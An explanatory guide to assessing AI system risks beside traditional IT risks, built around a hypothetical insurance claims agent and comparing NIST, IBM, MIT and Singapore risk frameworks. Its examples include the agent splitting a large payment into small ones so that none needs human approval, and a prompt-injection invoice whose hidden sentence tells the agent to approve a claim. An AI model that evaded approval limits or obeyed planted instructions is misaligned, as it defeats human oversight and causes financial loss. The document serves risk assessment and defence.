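# Assessing the risks of an AI system: model, integration, autonomy and learning risks beside the traditional IT categories

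## What IT risk assessment covers and what AI adds

IT risk assessment means finding out what could go wrong with an organisation's information and technology, judging how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do, and recording the results so that somebody can decide how to respond. The method is older than the AI systems that organisations now run, but most of it still applies to them. A server that hosts an AI model can lose power like any other server, and a thief can steal the customer records on it. But an AI system can also fail while the server is up, the network is secure and the software is running exactly as its engineers built it. An assessor who asks only the usual questions may have nowhere to record this kind of failure.

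### How a conventional assessment works

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidance on IT risk assessment for federal agencies, and private firms can use it too. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", a definition taken from the White House budget office. This is too broad to use directly, so assessors break each risk into parts. In *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) ask for four: an asset, a threat, a vulnerability and an impact.

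For example, a retailer might process all its card payments through one server. The assets are the server and the sales that depend on it (people, data, buildings and services can also be assets). The threat is a power cut. The vulnerability, the weakness that lets the threat do harm, is that the building has no backup power. The impact is the sales the retailer loses while the server is down, plus any customers who don't come back.

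The assessor then estimates likelihood, from past records if there are any. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the team behind a retailer's website asks the local power company how reliable the supply has been, and uses the answer to decide whether a backup generator is worth buying. Likelihood and impact together give the exposure:

exposure = likelihood × impact

Suppose a serious power cut has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cost £200,000. The exposure is £20,000 a year. A generator is a control, which is anything that makes the event less likely or less harmful. If the generator cuts the chance to 1%, the exposure falls to £2,000 a year. This is the residual risk, the part that remains with the control in place. A generator that costs £5,000 a year is worth buying because it reduces the exposure by £18,000 a year.

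All of this goes into a risk register, a table with one row for each risk. Senior managers state how much residual risk they will accept, and the statement must be precise enough to check. In NIST's example, an email service must not be interrupted for more than five minutes during core hours. The organisation ranks the risks by exposure, responds to them, watches for changes and then repeats the process.

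The weak point is the first step, identifying the risks. Quinn and colleagues warn that a risk missed at this stage will be missing from all the analysis that follows. To help identify risks, assessors work from standard prompts, and the best known are three properties of information: confidentiality (only the right people can see it), integrity (nobody has wrongly altered or destroyed it) and availability (it is there when people need it). IT assessments commonly add questions about change (will an update break something?), suppliers and compliance with the law. From here on, "traditional IT risk" means the risks that fall under these six headings.

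A wrong answer from an AI model fits badly under any of these categories, even integrity, which seems closest, because nobody has altered any data. The sample threats that Quinn and colleagues list include careless and malicious insiders, outside attackers, software defects, crashes, utility outages and natural disasters, but not software that works as built and still gets the answer wrong. The guidance's stated scope now covers every kind of uncertainty that can affect information and technology, so the method doesn't exclude AI failures, but the sample threats don't bring them to mind.

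### The assumptions underneath

Behind those prompts are three assumptions about how software behaves.

Traditional IT risk assessment relies on specified behaviour, reproducible faults and change control. A payment server has a written specification, so testers can look for faults by checking whether the server departs from it. If payments fail whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe, an engineer can enter the same name, reproduce the failure, and find and correct the faulty line of code. Under change control, a new version goes live only after somebody has requested, tested and approved it. The server stays the same between approvals, so last quarter's assessment still describes it if no new version has gone live since.

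Ordinary software doesn't always meet these assumptions. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) describes the "Heisenbug", a fault that vanishes when an engineer attaches a tool to look for it, because the tool changes the program's timing. Conventional programs that run several processes at once can have these faults too. The assumptions are approximations that are good enough for most IT, but with AI they fail more often and by a wider margin.

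### Where machine learning departs from classical software

Most current AI systems are built with machine learning. A training procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large body of examples, so engineers do not write out the rules. Steimers and Schneider, who work at a German institute for occupational safety, compare machine learning with classical software at several points.

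Machine learning differs most from classical development in how the system is specified. Classical developers turn a written specification into code. In machine learning, the training data have to convey the specification implicitly, so anything missing from the data is also missing from the specification. For example, a system that learned to find people in social-network photographs may fail to recognise factory workers in protective equipment, because its training data contained none. Nobody decided that the system should ignore these workers, and there is no document in which a reviewer could have spotted the mistake.

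AI systems are also harder to test. A tester of ordinary software can check the limits of what a program accepts, such as by trying 0, 1, 100 and 101 in a field that takes numbers from 1 to 100. Photographs and free text have no such limits, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Steimers and Schneider suggest narrowing the task where possible. For example, a robot arm that must never grip a human needs to recognise humans in every posture and outfit. Allowing it to grip only certain workpieces serves the same safety goal and is much easier to test, because the arm then needs to recognise only a short list of objects.

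An engineer can trace a conventional program's steps backwards to see why it did what it did, but this is close to impossible with a large neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI. This problem is separate from randomness. According to the paper, the same model gives the same output for the same input, and AI only looks erratic because its tasks are so complicated. The exception is a system that keeps learning while in use, which can move away from its original specification and is difficult to validate. The claim about determinism is now somewhat dated, because language models commonly pick each word partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. Even when an engineer can reproduce a fault exactly, they may not be able to tell why it happened.

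Steimers and Schneider drew up their list of eight sources of risk from research papers, draft regulation and work on standards, then checked it against investigations of fatal accidents. Some of the accidents came from weak hardware, which was not on the list, so they added it. This is a sensible way to build a list, and lists that have not been checked this way may have similar gaps. The paper contains no failure rates, so an assessor can use it to decide where to look for risks but not to estimate how often failures will occur.

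### NIST's list of new and increased risks

Appendix B of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, lists 14 ways in which AI risks are new or greater compared with those of traditional software. NIST does not sort them by assumption, so the matching below is an interpretation, and a few items could go in more than one place.

| Item in NIST's list | Assumption it breaks | How |
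|---|---|---|
| Training data may not represent the setting of use, and a true answer may not exist or be available | Specified behaviour | The tester has no standard to test against |
| Systems depend on large and complex training data | Specified behaviour | The data do the specification's job, and nobody can read them all |
| Failures of large pre-trained models are hard to predict | Specified behaviour | Some properties emerge in training without anyone designing them |
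| Testing standards are immature, and it is hard to decide what to test | Specified behaviour | Test cases normally come from the specification |
| Models are opaque, with doubts about reproducibility | Reproducible faults | An engineer may see the fault again and still not find its cause |
| A model may contain billions of decision points | Reproducible faults | Nobody can step through them |
| Pre-trained models add statistical uncertainty | Reproducible faults | The organisation using the model usually cannot repeat its training |
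| Side effects are hard to detect except by statistics | Reproducible faults | Each single case can look acceptable |
| Changes during training may fundamentally alter performance | Change control | A small change in the data can have effects that no reviewer can trace in advance |
| Data become stale or detached from their original context | Change control | The world changes, and nobody files a change request |
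| Drift calls for more frequent maintenance | Change control | Approval at release says little about accuracy a year later |

Two items remain. AI systems can combine data on a scale that creates new privacy risks. This extends the traditional idea of confidentiality, because harmless records may identify a person once they are joined. AI development also uses a lot of computing power, which harms the environment. This harm belongs in an organisation's record of its risks, but it breaks none of the three assumptions.

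Stale data can make an assessment out of date even when nobody changes the system. A model that estimates repair costs from photographs may be accurate when it goes live, but if building materials then become more expensive, its estimates will be too low. The servers will still run normally and the change log will be empty, so a reviewer who relies on change control to trigger a new assessment will not start one. NIST adds in the main text of the framework that some risks are latent at first and may increase as AI systems adapt. It also points out that a firm deploying someone else's pre-trained model may not recognise that its own use brings different risks from those the developer saw.

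Appendix B also lists what existing guidance could not do, such as manage harmful bias, deal with generative AI and fully address attacks peculiar to machine learning. Those attacks include evasion (designing inputs that produce a wrong output), model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and membership inference (working out whether a person's record was in the training data). The list covers guidance from before 2023, so an assessor should not cite it as a description of current guidance. NIST released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 and received more than 1,400 comments. According to NIST (2026), the feedback confirmed that organizations need practical guidance that builds on their existing cybersecurity practices. This supports adding questions to the existing assessment rather than setting up a second one.

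### AI in the enterprise's list of risks

*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) explains how the risk registers that teams keep for their own systems should feed into the enterprise risk profile, the short ranked list that reaches senior leaders. NIST released it on 22 October 2026 as a draft revision of Special Publication 800-221. NIST's announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists the disciplines that make up information and communications technology (ICT) risk: cybersecurity, privacy, supply chain, operational technology (the computers that run machinery), the Internet of Things and "super intelligence". US federal agencies have used "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in official documents since an executive order of 2026. The term covers AI of any capability, including a modest tool for reading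 invoices.

AI has not appeared consistently in these lists. A 2022 draft of the companion volume from NIST listed artificial intelligence as a type of ICT risk. The abstract of the final version, *Information and Communications Technology (ICT) Risk Outcomes* by Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, mentions only cybersecurity, privacy and supply chain, though as examples rather than a complete list. A footnote in the December 2025 guidance from Quinn and colleagues includes AI again. That wording may still change, since the comment period runs until 7 December 2026.

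AI findings therefore belong in the same risk register as other findings, described in terms of money, mission and reputation so that the risks can be compared. A single heading for AI gives the assessor a place to file findings but no guidance on what to look for.

### Four dimensions and a rule for sorting

For that purpose it helps to divide AI risk by cause.

- *Model risk* is the risk that a model, with its parameters unchanged, gives outputs that are wrong or unfit for their use. Banking rules use the same phrase for a defined class of models, so a bank should make clear which sense it means.
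- *Integration risk* arises where a model connects to data, tools, other software, suppliers and people.
- *Autonomy risk* is the risk that a system chooses and carries out actions that nobody instructed or authorised.
- *Learning risk* is the risk that training, retraining or stored memory changes a system harmfully, or exposes the data it learned from.

Failures are sorted by their primary cause. A hypothetical example shows why the cause matters. An insurer handles claims with an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. The agent pays £4,000 on a claim worth £1,000.

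The model may have misread a photograph of a stained ceiling and greatly overestimated the damage. This is model risk, because the model made the error without having changed. Alternatively, the model may have read the photograph correctly, but the link to the policy database supplied details of another customer's policy. This is integration risk, which covers connections that pass on bad content or give a system more access than its task requires. The agent may also have failed to get approval for a large payment and split it into several small ones that needed none. This is autonomy risk, because nobody told the agent to do that. Finally, the insurer may have retrained the model on last year's settlements, some of them fraudulent. If the new version learned from them to accept inflated claims, that is learning risk.

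Whatever the cause, the accounts show the same £3,000 overpayment and the register would show the same impact, but the remedies have little in common. More testing on photographs of ceilings won't fix a faulty database link, for example, and fraudulent training data will still be there after the link is repaired. If the agent overpays because a power cut left it with half a file, that is an availability failure and stays under traditional IT risk.

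Some cases will have more than one cause. For example, the agent that split the payment could do so only because it had access to the payment system and no limit on the daily total. A reasonable approach is to enter the risk once, under the heading of the single correction that would most directly have prevented the loss, and to note the other cause in the same row so that the exposure is counted only once. Competent assessors may still disagree about which correction that is.

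These four dimensions are a working division, and no known standard uses exactly these. Published lists of AI risks divide the subject differently. For example, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, uses six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Those are mostly qualities a good system should have, while the four used here are places where a failure can begin.

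Sorting risks by cause makes some problems easy to miss, and unfairness is the clearest example. If the claims agent makes lower offers to customers in one district, the cause could be the model, a data feed or the last round of retraining, but none of the four headings prompts the assessor to look for the pattern. The impact column of the register therefore has to record who bears the loss as well as how large it is.

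## Describing the system and choosing a list of risks

The assessor's first job is to write down what the system is for, what it can reach and how it changes over time, because an inventory entry such as "AI for claims" does not give enough detail to judge what might go wrong. Lists of AI risks run to dozens or hundreds of entries, so they are more useful once the assessor can use this description to decide which ones to discard.

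Some governments also start with a description of the system. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026) breaks down the risk management that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and the first item is a characterisation of the system. Canada goes into more detail. A federal project that automates a decision about people must complete a questionnaire before any code ships, with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. The questions cover the intent of the design, the sources of data, the logic of the algorithm, privacy, bias, transparency and what people do if the system fails. The answers place the system on one of four levels. The lowest requires basic documentation, while the highest requires outside peer review and a way for a person to override the system while it runs. The questionnaire is mandatory only for federal projects,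 but any firm can use the questions.

### What to record

Eight items cover most of the information needed for the later analysis. The table gives them for an invented insurer's claims agent, the example used from here on. All figures for this example are illustrative.

| Item | The claims agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decides whether household insurance claims are valid and how much to pay. It handles 10,000 claims a month, averaging $400 |
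| Model and supplier | A language model that also reads images, licensed from an outside supplier |
| Data | Customers' emails and attachments, such as photographs and invoices, and the records in the customer database |
| Tools and permissions | Reads the claims inbox, queries the customer database and pays up to $1,000 without approval. A human claims handler must approve anything larger |
| Memory | Keeps notes on customers and rereads them when the same customer claims again |
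| Update process | The insurer retrains it each quarter on its own past decisions |
| People affected | Customers, claims handlers, and other policyholders, whose premiums pay for its mistakes |
| When it is wrong | A customer who gets too little can appeal to a handler. Nobody routinely checks payments of up to $1,000 |

The system's stated purpose should be narrow enough to show which uses fall outside it. The same language model could probably advise a customer on whether to sue a builder, but the insurer has never tested it for that.

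A description of the system's tools needs more than product names. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, recommend describing an agent by the actions it can carry out. They point out that different search tools do much the same thing, while a single connection to a code-hosting service may let an agent both read and change code. In the insurer's case, "customer database" wouldn't show whether the claims agent can edit the database or only query it. The agent can only query it, so it might disclose a record, whereas an agent that could also edit the database might change somebody's cover.

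Limits need to be described with the same care. The $1,000 limit applies to each payment, and the agent has no limit on its daily or monthly total. In a normal month it pays out about $4 million (10,000 claims at an average of $400). If it paid every claim at the limit, the total would be $10 million, without any payment needing approval. The total could be even higher, because the limit doesn't prevent the agent from paying the same claim twice.

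An assessor who records only the model and its tools has no reason to ask about memory and updates, which are easy to leave out because they look like storage and maintenance. Both create risks. Because the system keeps notes, two customers with identical damage may get different offers, and a false statement in an email could affect a claim the customer makes two years later. With quarterly retraining, a decision nobody corrected can become a training example.

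The last row of the table shows that the insurer could miss overpayments, because customers who receive too much usually have no reason to complain, unlike those who receive too little. If the average payment drifted up by 2%, the insurer would lose $80,000 a month, but no single payment would look odd and complaints might even fall. The description should record this absence of checks as well as the tools, along with anything the assessor could not find out, such as what the supplier trained the model on.

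### The same system under old and new headings

Once the system is described, the assessor can ask what could go wrong with each part as ordinary IT, and what could go wrong because an AI model uses it. The table lists one risk of each kind for each part, and sorts the AI risks by their primary cause.

| Part of the system | Traditional IT risk | AI risk | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim decisions | A server fails and claims wait (availability) | The model mistakes an old stain for new damage and offers too much | Model |
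| Emails and attachments | An attachment carries malware (integrity) | An invoice contains a hidden sentence telling the agent to approve the claim, and the agent obeys | Integration |
| Customer database | A thief copies the records (confidentiality) | The agent's account can open every customer's record, although each claim concerns one customer | Integration |
| Model supplier | The supplier has an outage (supplier) | The supplier replaces the version the insurer relies on, and the new one reads invoices differently | Integration |
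| Payments | A software fault sends a payment twice (integrity) | The agent pays an $1,800 claim as two payments of $900, so that neither needs approval | Autonomy |
| Notes on customers | A disk fails and the notes are lost (availability) | A false note about an earlier fraud lowers a customer's later offers | Learning |
| Quarterly retraining | An engineer releases a new version without approval (change) | The new version learns from inflated claims that the old one paid | Learning |
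| Treatment of customers | The insurer keeps records for longer than the law allows (compliance) | Customers in one district get lower offers for the same damage | Depends on the cause |

The insurer's existing IT assessment probably covers most of the second column, so the extra work is in the third. Some controls help with both. If the agent's account could open only the record of the customer whose claim it is handling, a thief who stole the account or a fraudster who tricked the agent would get less. Other controls work only for the second column's risks. A malware scanner will pass the invoice with the hidden sentence, because the file contains only text.

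However, one person assessing one system will miss some risks. Published lists help catch them, and the three below sort risks differently enough to be useful for different tasks.

### IBM's AI Risk Atlas

*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin et al., 2025) describes a list of risks that IBM built from earlier research, real cases and expert opinion. The list groups risks by where they originate. Input risks come from the training data, inference risks arise while the model processes a request, and output risks lie in what the model produces. A fourth category, non-technical risks, covers law, governance and effects on society. For the claims agent, fraudulent settlements in the training data would be an input risk, the invoice with the hidden sentence would be an inference risk, and an invented policy clause in the agent's reasons for refusing a claim would be an output risk.

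Each risk also has a label for how it differs between generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and older kinds of AI. The online version, IBM's *AI risk atlas*, listed 52 risks in February 2025. Nine have the label "traditional", 26 "amplified" and 17 "specific".

"Traditional" here means traditional AI, such as a model that scores loan applications, so the category excludes power cuts and failed disks. Two examples of traditional risks are data poisoning, where someone deliberately corrupts the data a model learns from, and reidentification, where someone works out who a person is from data that no longer contains names. Either could happen with a small fraud-detection model trained on a spreadsheet.

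"Amplified" risks are those that existed before generative AI but that it makes worse. Examples include membership inference, which NIST also lists, and poor model accuracy. An older model that sorts claims into "valid" and "invalid" can be inaccurate, but a model that writes a full explanation of each decision can be wrong in many more ways.

"Specific" means specific to generative AI. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in the text that a model reads, as with the insurer's invoice. The other is hallucination, in which a model produces content that is false or unsupported by its training data and input, such as an invented policy clause, which a model that outputs only a score between 0 and 100 cannot produce.

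These labels save work for an organisation that has assessed an older AI model and is now replacing it with a generative one. It can review its findings on the traditional risks, reassess the amplified ones and assess the specific ones from scratch. The labels are less useful to a firm with no earlier AI, because even the "traditional" risks are new to it.

The February 2025 list also covers little about agents. For example, it has no entry for a system that carries out an unauthorised action. IBM covers agents in separate guidance, which lists "unsupervised autonomy" as a new risk and "misaligned actions" as an amplified one. That guidance also lists data bias as new with agents, whereas the atlas labels it amplified. An assessor should treat the labels as a rough guide to what has changed and shouldn't use them to decide how serious a risk is.

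### The MIT AI Risk Repository

IBM wrote its own list of risks, while researchers at MIT and several other institutions mostly compiled theirs from existing lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 777 risks from 43 frameworks. The fourth version of the database added nine frameworks (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). The current edition of the study, from March 2026, includes 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI risk repository*, 2026).

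The repository sorts these risks by cause and by subject. Its causal taxonomy distinguishes whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as privacy and security, misinformation, and human-computer interaction, divided into 24 subdomains. When the claims agent misreads a photograph, an AI system has caused the harm unintentionally after deployment, and the subdomain is "lack of capability or robustness".

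Like the four dimensions, the causal taxonomy sorts risks by cause, but it doesn't show which part of the system an engineer should repair. If the agent overpaid because the database link supplied the wrong customer's policy, an assessor might well give the same three answers as for the misread photograph. The timing question is also hard to answer for a system that the insurer retrains every quarter, since each new version comes after one deployment and before another. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their categories simplify these cycles.

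Their most useful finding for an assessor is that no framework covers every subdomain of risk, and the average one omits about two thirds of them. In the 2024 edition, the average framework mentioned 7 of 23 subdomains, and the broadest mentioned 16. The current edition includes almost twice as many frameworks, which mention an average of 8 of 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. Only 7% of them include the added subdomain, which concerns risks from interactions between AI agents.

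An organisation that adopts one list as its complete set of questions will probably leave out whole subjects without having decided to. A narrow list can still be appropriate. A security team, for example, has good reason to leave out the effect of AI on employment. The figures measure only whether a framework mentions a subject, so a framework with a single vague sentence on privacy gets the same credit as one that describes ten privacy risks in detail.

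The repository gives no likelihood or severity for any risk and doesn't show how one risk affects another. It also leaves out frameworks written for a single sector, so an insurer would have to look for insurance guidance elsewhere. Nobody has formally tested whether independent users would sort a new risk the same way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative separately publishes a survey in which experts judge which risks will cause the worst harm, and a tracker of reported incidents. An assessor should not use the number of repository entries on a risk to estimate its likelihood or severity, because that number shows how often people have written about the risk, which may have little to do with how often it happens.

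### The Agentic Risk and Capability framework

Khoo and colleagues, who work at GovTech Singapore and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, wrote their framework of December 2025 for agents alone. It divides an agent into three elements:

- *Components* are the language model, its instructions, its tools and its memory.
- *Design* covers how several agents work together, what each one has permission to do, and how people monitor them.
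- *Capabilities* are the actions the system can carry out by itself, such as paying money, running code or searching the internet.

Component and design risks apply to every agent, since every agent has components and a design. Capability risks apply only to agents with the relevant capability, so an agent that can do less has a shorter assessment.

Each entry in the risk register has to link an element of the system to a way of failing and then to a harm. The agent itself can perform badly, an outsider can manipulate it, or a tool or resource can malfunction. For example, the claims agent has the capability to make business transactions. If it exceeds its approval limit, the insurer loses money on payments nobody approved. The framework's draft register already includes this risk, along with poisoned memory, sensitive data leaking from one user's context into another's, and an agent deleting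 files without instruction.

The assessor then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and drops any that fall below a threshold the organisation has set. The paper works through two hypothetical systems. One, a research assistant that searches the web and writes reports, has 38 applicable risks. Thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood reduce these to 10, for which the framework recommends 17 controls. The other, a coding agent that builds web applications for people who can't program, has 48 applicable risks. Of these, 25 remain, partly because its owner set the likelihood threshold at 3 instead of 4.

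A risk has to reach both thresholds to stay on the list, so under the research assistant's settings a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would be dropped. An attack that made an insurer's claims agent pay thousands of false claims in one night could have those scores. A simple correction is for the insurer to keep every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely it seems.

The framework is also new, and Khoo and colleagues say that it has had no empirical evaluation, so there is no evidence yet that organisations using it miss fewer risks. The worked examples also don't fully match the draft register. The ten risks that remain for the research assistant include choosing the wrong tool, although the paper says this assistant has no choice of tools. An assessor should use the wording of each risk to check that it applies.

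Retraining is a more important omission for the insurer. The draft register has an entry for models that arrive poisoned from an untrusted source, but the framework's elements don't include the update process. An assessor who worked through the elements one by one would cover the claims agent's notes under memory, but might never ask what the agent learns from its own decisions each quarter.

### Which list to use for which task

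The Singapore framework is the best starting point for an agent because its elements match the system description most closely. The claims agent plans its work, interprets images, makes payments and queries stored data, so the assessor lists the risks the framework attaches to those capabilities. The agent doesn't search the internet or run code, so the assessor leaves out the risks of doing so. Most of the framework wouldn't apply to a model with no tools, such as one that only scores claims for a human to decide, so IBM's atlas is a better starting point for that kind of system.

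The atlas also suits conversations with people who don't work on AI. Each entry gives the reason a risk matters and, where possible, a public example. Bagehorn and colleagues report that companies have used it to begin discussions about deploying AI and to record which risks they judged irrelevant. That record is worth keeping because it lets a later reviewer tell the risks somebody rejected from those nobody considered. For the claims agent, the atlas's section on training data supplies the questions about retraining that the Singapore framework lacks.

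MIT's 24 subdomains work best at the end, as a check for missing subjects. Reading all 1,725 entries would take days and produce many near-duplicates, but going through the subdomains takes about an hour. For each one, the assessor either cites a row in the risk register or writes a sentence explaining why it doesn't apply.

Using more than one list creates some duplication, since different lists use different names for the same risk. IBM offers open-source software that links entries across lists. In IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, for example, the entry for evasion attacks also includes MIT's categories, which classify the risk as caused by humans, intentional, occurring after deployment, and part of system security. The software can also use a language model to suggest which risks matter for a described use. This may save time, but a person who knows the system should check both the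 risks the model suggested and those it left out.

In the insurer's case, the check against MIT's subdomains would identify "unequal performance across groups", a form of unfairness that an assessor can miss when sorting risks by cause. To find out whether the claims agent has this problem, the insurer needs to compare the agent's offers for similar damage across districts, ages and other groups. The system description lists emails, attachments and customer records as data, but does not show whether those records contain the information needed for the comparison. The assessor has to find this out before scoring the risk.

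## Model risk: measuring wrong outputs and declining accuracy

Before the insurer can measure model risk, it has to decide what counts as a wrong output. Refusing a valid claim is clearly wrong, but offering $410 for damage worth $400 probably isn't. Suppose the insurer counts a decision as wrong if the claims agent misjudges whether the claim is valid, or if its payment differs by more than 10% from what an experienced handler with the full file would pay. By that standard, the agent gets 390 of its 10,000 decisions wrong in its first month, an error rate of 3.9%. Unless the insurer records this baseline, nobody can show later that the agent has become less accurate.

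### How accuracy falls without a fault

A model can drift, meaning that it becomes less accurate because the cases it handles change, even if its parameters and the software around it stay the same.

- *The inputs change.* After a storm, the agent receives far more photographs of damaged roofs, which it has always judged badly. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- *The mix of outcomes changes.* Suppose fraudulent claims rise from 200 a month to 400 but look just like the old ones. An agent that catches 80% of them now misses 80 a month instead of 40, although it is no worse at recognising fraud. This is label shift.
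- *The relation between inputs and correct answers changes.* When repair prices rise, as in the earlier example of dearer building materials, the correct answer changes although the photograph looks the same. This is concept drift.

One event can cause all of these. A storm brings more roof claims, perhaps more false ones, and a shortage of builders. Separating them still helps, because an assessor can see a change in the inputs as soon as the claims arrive, but a change in repair prices does not show in the photographs. The assessor can find it only by comparing the agent's answers with correct ones.

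The insurer's figures could look much the same if its supplier replaced a hosted model without telling anyone. This is an integration risk, but the assessor needs to rule it out before blaming drift. The supplier may give little help. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that OpenAI had not published test results for every update to its older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. James Zou, who co-wrote a study of the two models, told the magazine that it was very difficult to say in general whether they were getting better or worse.

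The insurer can run its own check by giving the agent the same set of old claims every week and comparing its answers with the agreed ones. Because the claims never change, a clear change in the results must come from the model, its instructions or its settings. The insurer should first run the set several times to learn how much the answers normally vary.

### The population stability index

The population stability index measures how far the mix of cases has moved from the mix the organisation expected. Lenders use it to check whether new applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit score. The assessor sorts the cases into categories, calculates a figure for each category and adds the figures up:

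index = sum of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here e is a category's expected share, a is its actual share, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the insurer expected 60% of claims to be simple, 30% medium and 10% complex, and a year later the actual shares are 45%, 35% and 20%.

| Claim type | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.288 | 0.043 |
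| Medium | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| Complex | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.120 |

No product can be negative, because a − e and the logarithm always have the same sign. A rise in one category therefore can't cancel out a fall in another. The logarithm gives extra weight to proportional change. The share of complex claims changed by 10 percentage points and that of simple claims by 15, but complex claims contribute more to the index because their share doubled.

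A common rule of thumb treats an index below 0.1 as a small change and one above 0.25 as a large one, which would make 0.12 moderate. These cut-offs are only a convention, and they don't measure how the change affects errors. To measure that, the insurer needs the agent's error rate for each type of claim. Suppose the rates are 2%, 4% and 15%, and stay constant.

| Claim type | Error rate | Wrong decisions a month, old mix | Wrong decisions a month, new mix |
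|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2% | 120 | 90 |
| Medium | 4% | 120 | 140 |
| Complex | 15% | 150 | 300 |
| Total | | 390 (3.9%) | 530 (5.3%) |

The agent now makes 140 more wrong decisions a month, an increase of more than a third, although it is no worse at any type of claim. The insurer could reduce the agent's errors by sending all complex claims to human handlers. The agent would then make 230 wrong decisions on the remaining 8,000 claims, or about 2.9%. The handlers would have 2,000 more claims to deal with and would make some mistakes of their own.

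### What the index misses

Suppose the mix stays at 60/30/10, but repair prices rise and the agent's error rate on simple claims goes from 2% to 6%. Wrong decisions rise from 390 to 630 a month, which is worse than in the previous example, but the index is zero.

The index can also rise while accuracy improves. If the mix moved to 75% simple, 20% medium and 5% complex, the index would be about 0.11, almost the same as before, but wrong decisions would fall to 305 a month because the agent would be getting easier work. An assessor should treat a high index as a reason to check the errors, and never use a low one as evidence that the agent is still accurate.

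The index also depends on how the categories are chosen. If roof and ceiling damage both count as medium, a switch from one to the other won't change the index. If a category is empty, the logarithm in the formula has no finite value, so assessors usually merge very small categories. Small samples are also a problem, because with only 50 claims in these three categories, chance alone would produce an average index of about 0.04.

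### Where the 91% figure comes from

Fiddler AI sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in how often models decline. Its *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* attributes the headline to a study by researchers from Harvard, MIT and other institutions. That study is almost certainly *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which tested something much narrower than the headline claims.

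Vela and colleagues used 32 datasets covering the weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 shares. On each they tried four standard kinds of model that predict a number, from a simple regression to a neural network. They simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training a model on a year of data and testing it at a random later date without retraining it. They divided the model's mean squared error at the later date by its error at the time of training, so a result of 2 means the error had doubled.

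The researchers tested 128 combinations of model and dataset and observed degradation in 91% of them. They don't say how much worse a model had to become to count as degraded. Of the 32 datasets, 26 covered flights or shares, and none of the models was a language model or analysed photographs. The 91% applies only to this experiment and doesn't show how many models in use are getting worse, so an assessor shouldn't enter it in a risk register as a likelihood.

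The detailed results are more useful. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year, then began to fail, while the simple regression stayed accurate. In other cases, the typical error hardly changed but the errors became more spread out, so an average would have hidden the problem. Vela and colleagues conclude that changes in the data alone can't explain when models fail, which is another reason not to rely on the index.

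They go further and describe the "aging" of models as a phenomenon separate from drift. The experiment doesn't fully support this. If the process that produced the data had stayed the same, a fixed model's average error should have stayed roughly the same too. It seems more likely that the relation between inputs and correct answers changed in ways that were hard to see in the data.

The insurer can repeat the experiment on its own records by running the version of the agent it used a year ago on each month's claims since then and plotting the errors against the version's age. This would estimate how quickly its model's accuracy declines. Retraining may slow the decline, but it brings separate dangers that belong under learning risk.

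### Choosing the correct answer

An error rate also depends on who defined the correct answers. A well-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic Systems released in 2018 to warn hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it independently on records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

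Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it produced alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. However, it identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

The researchers also calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Plain accuracy would have been a poor measure here. Based on the study's figures, the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, but a model that never produced an alert would have classified about 93% correctly.

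Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

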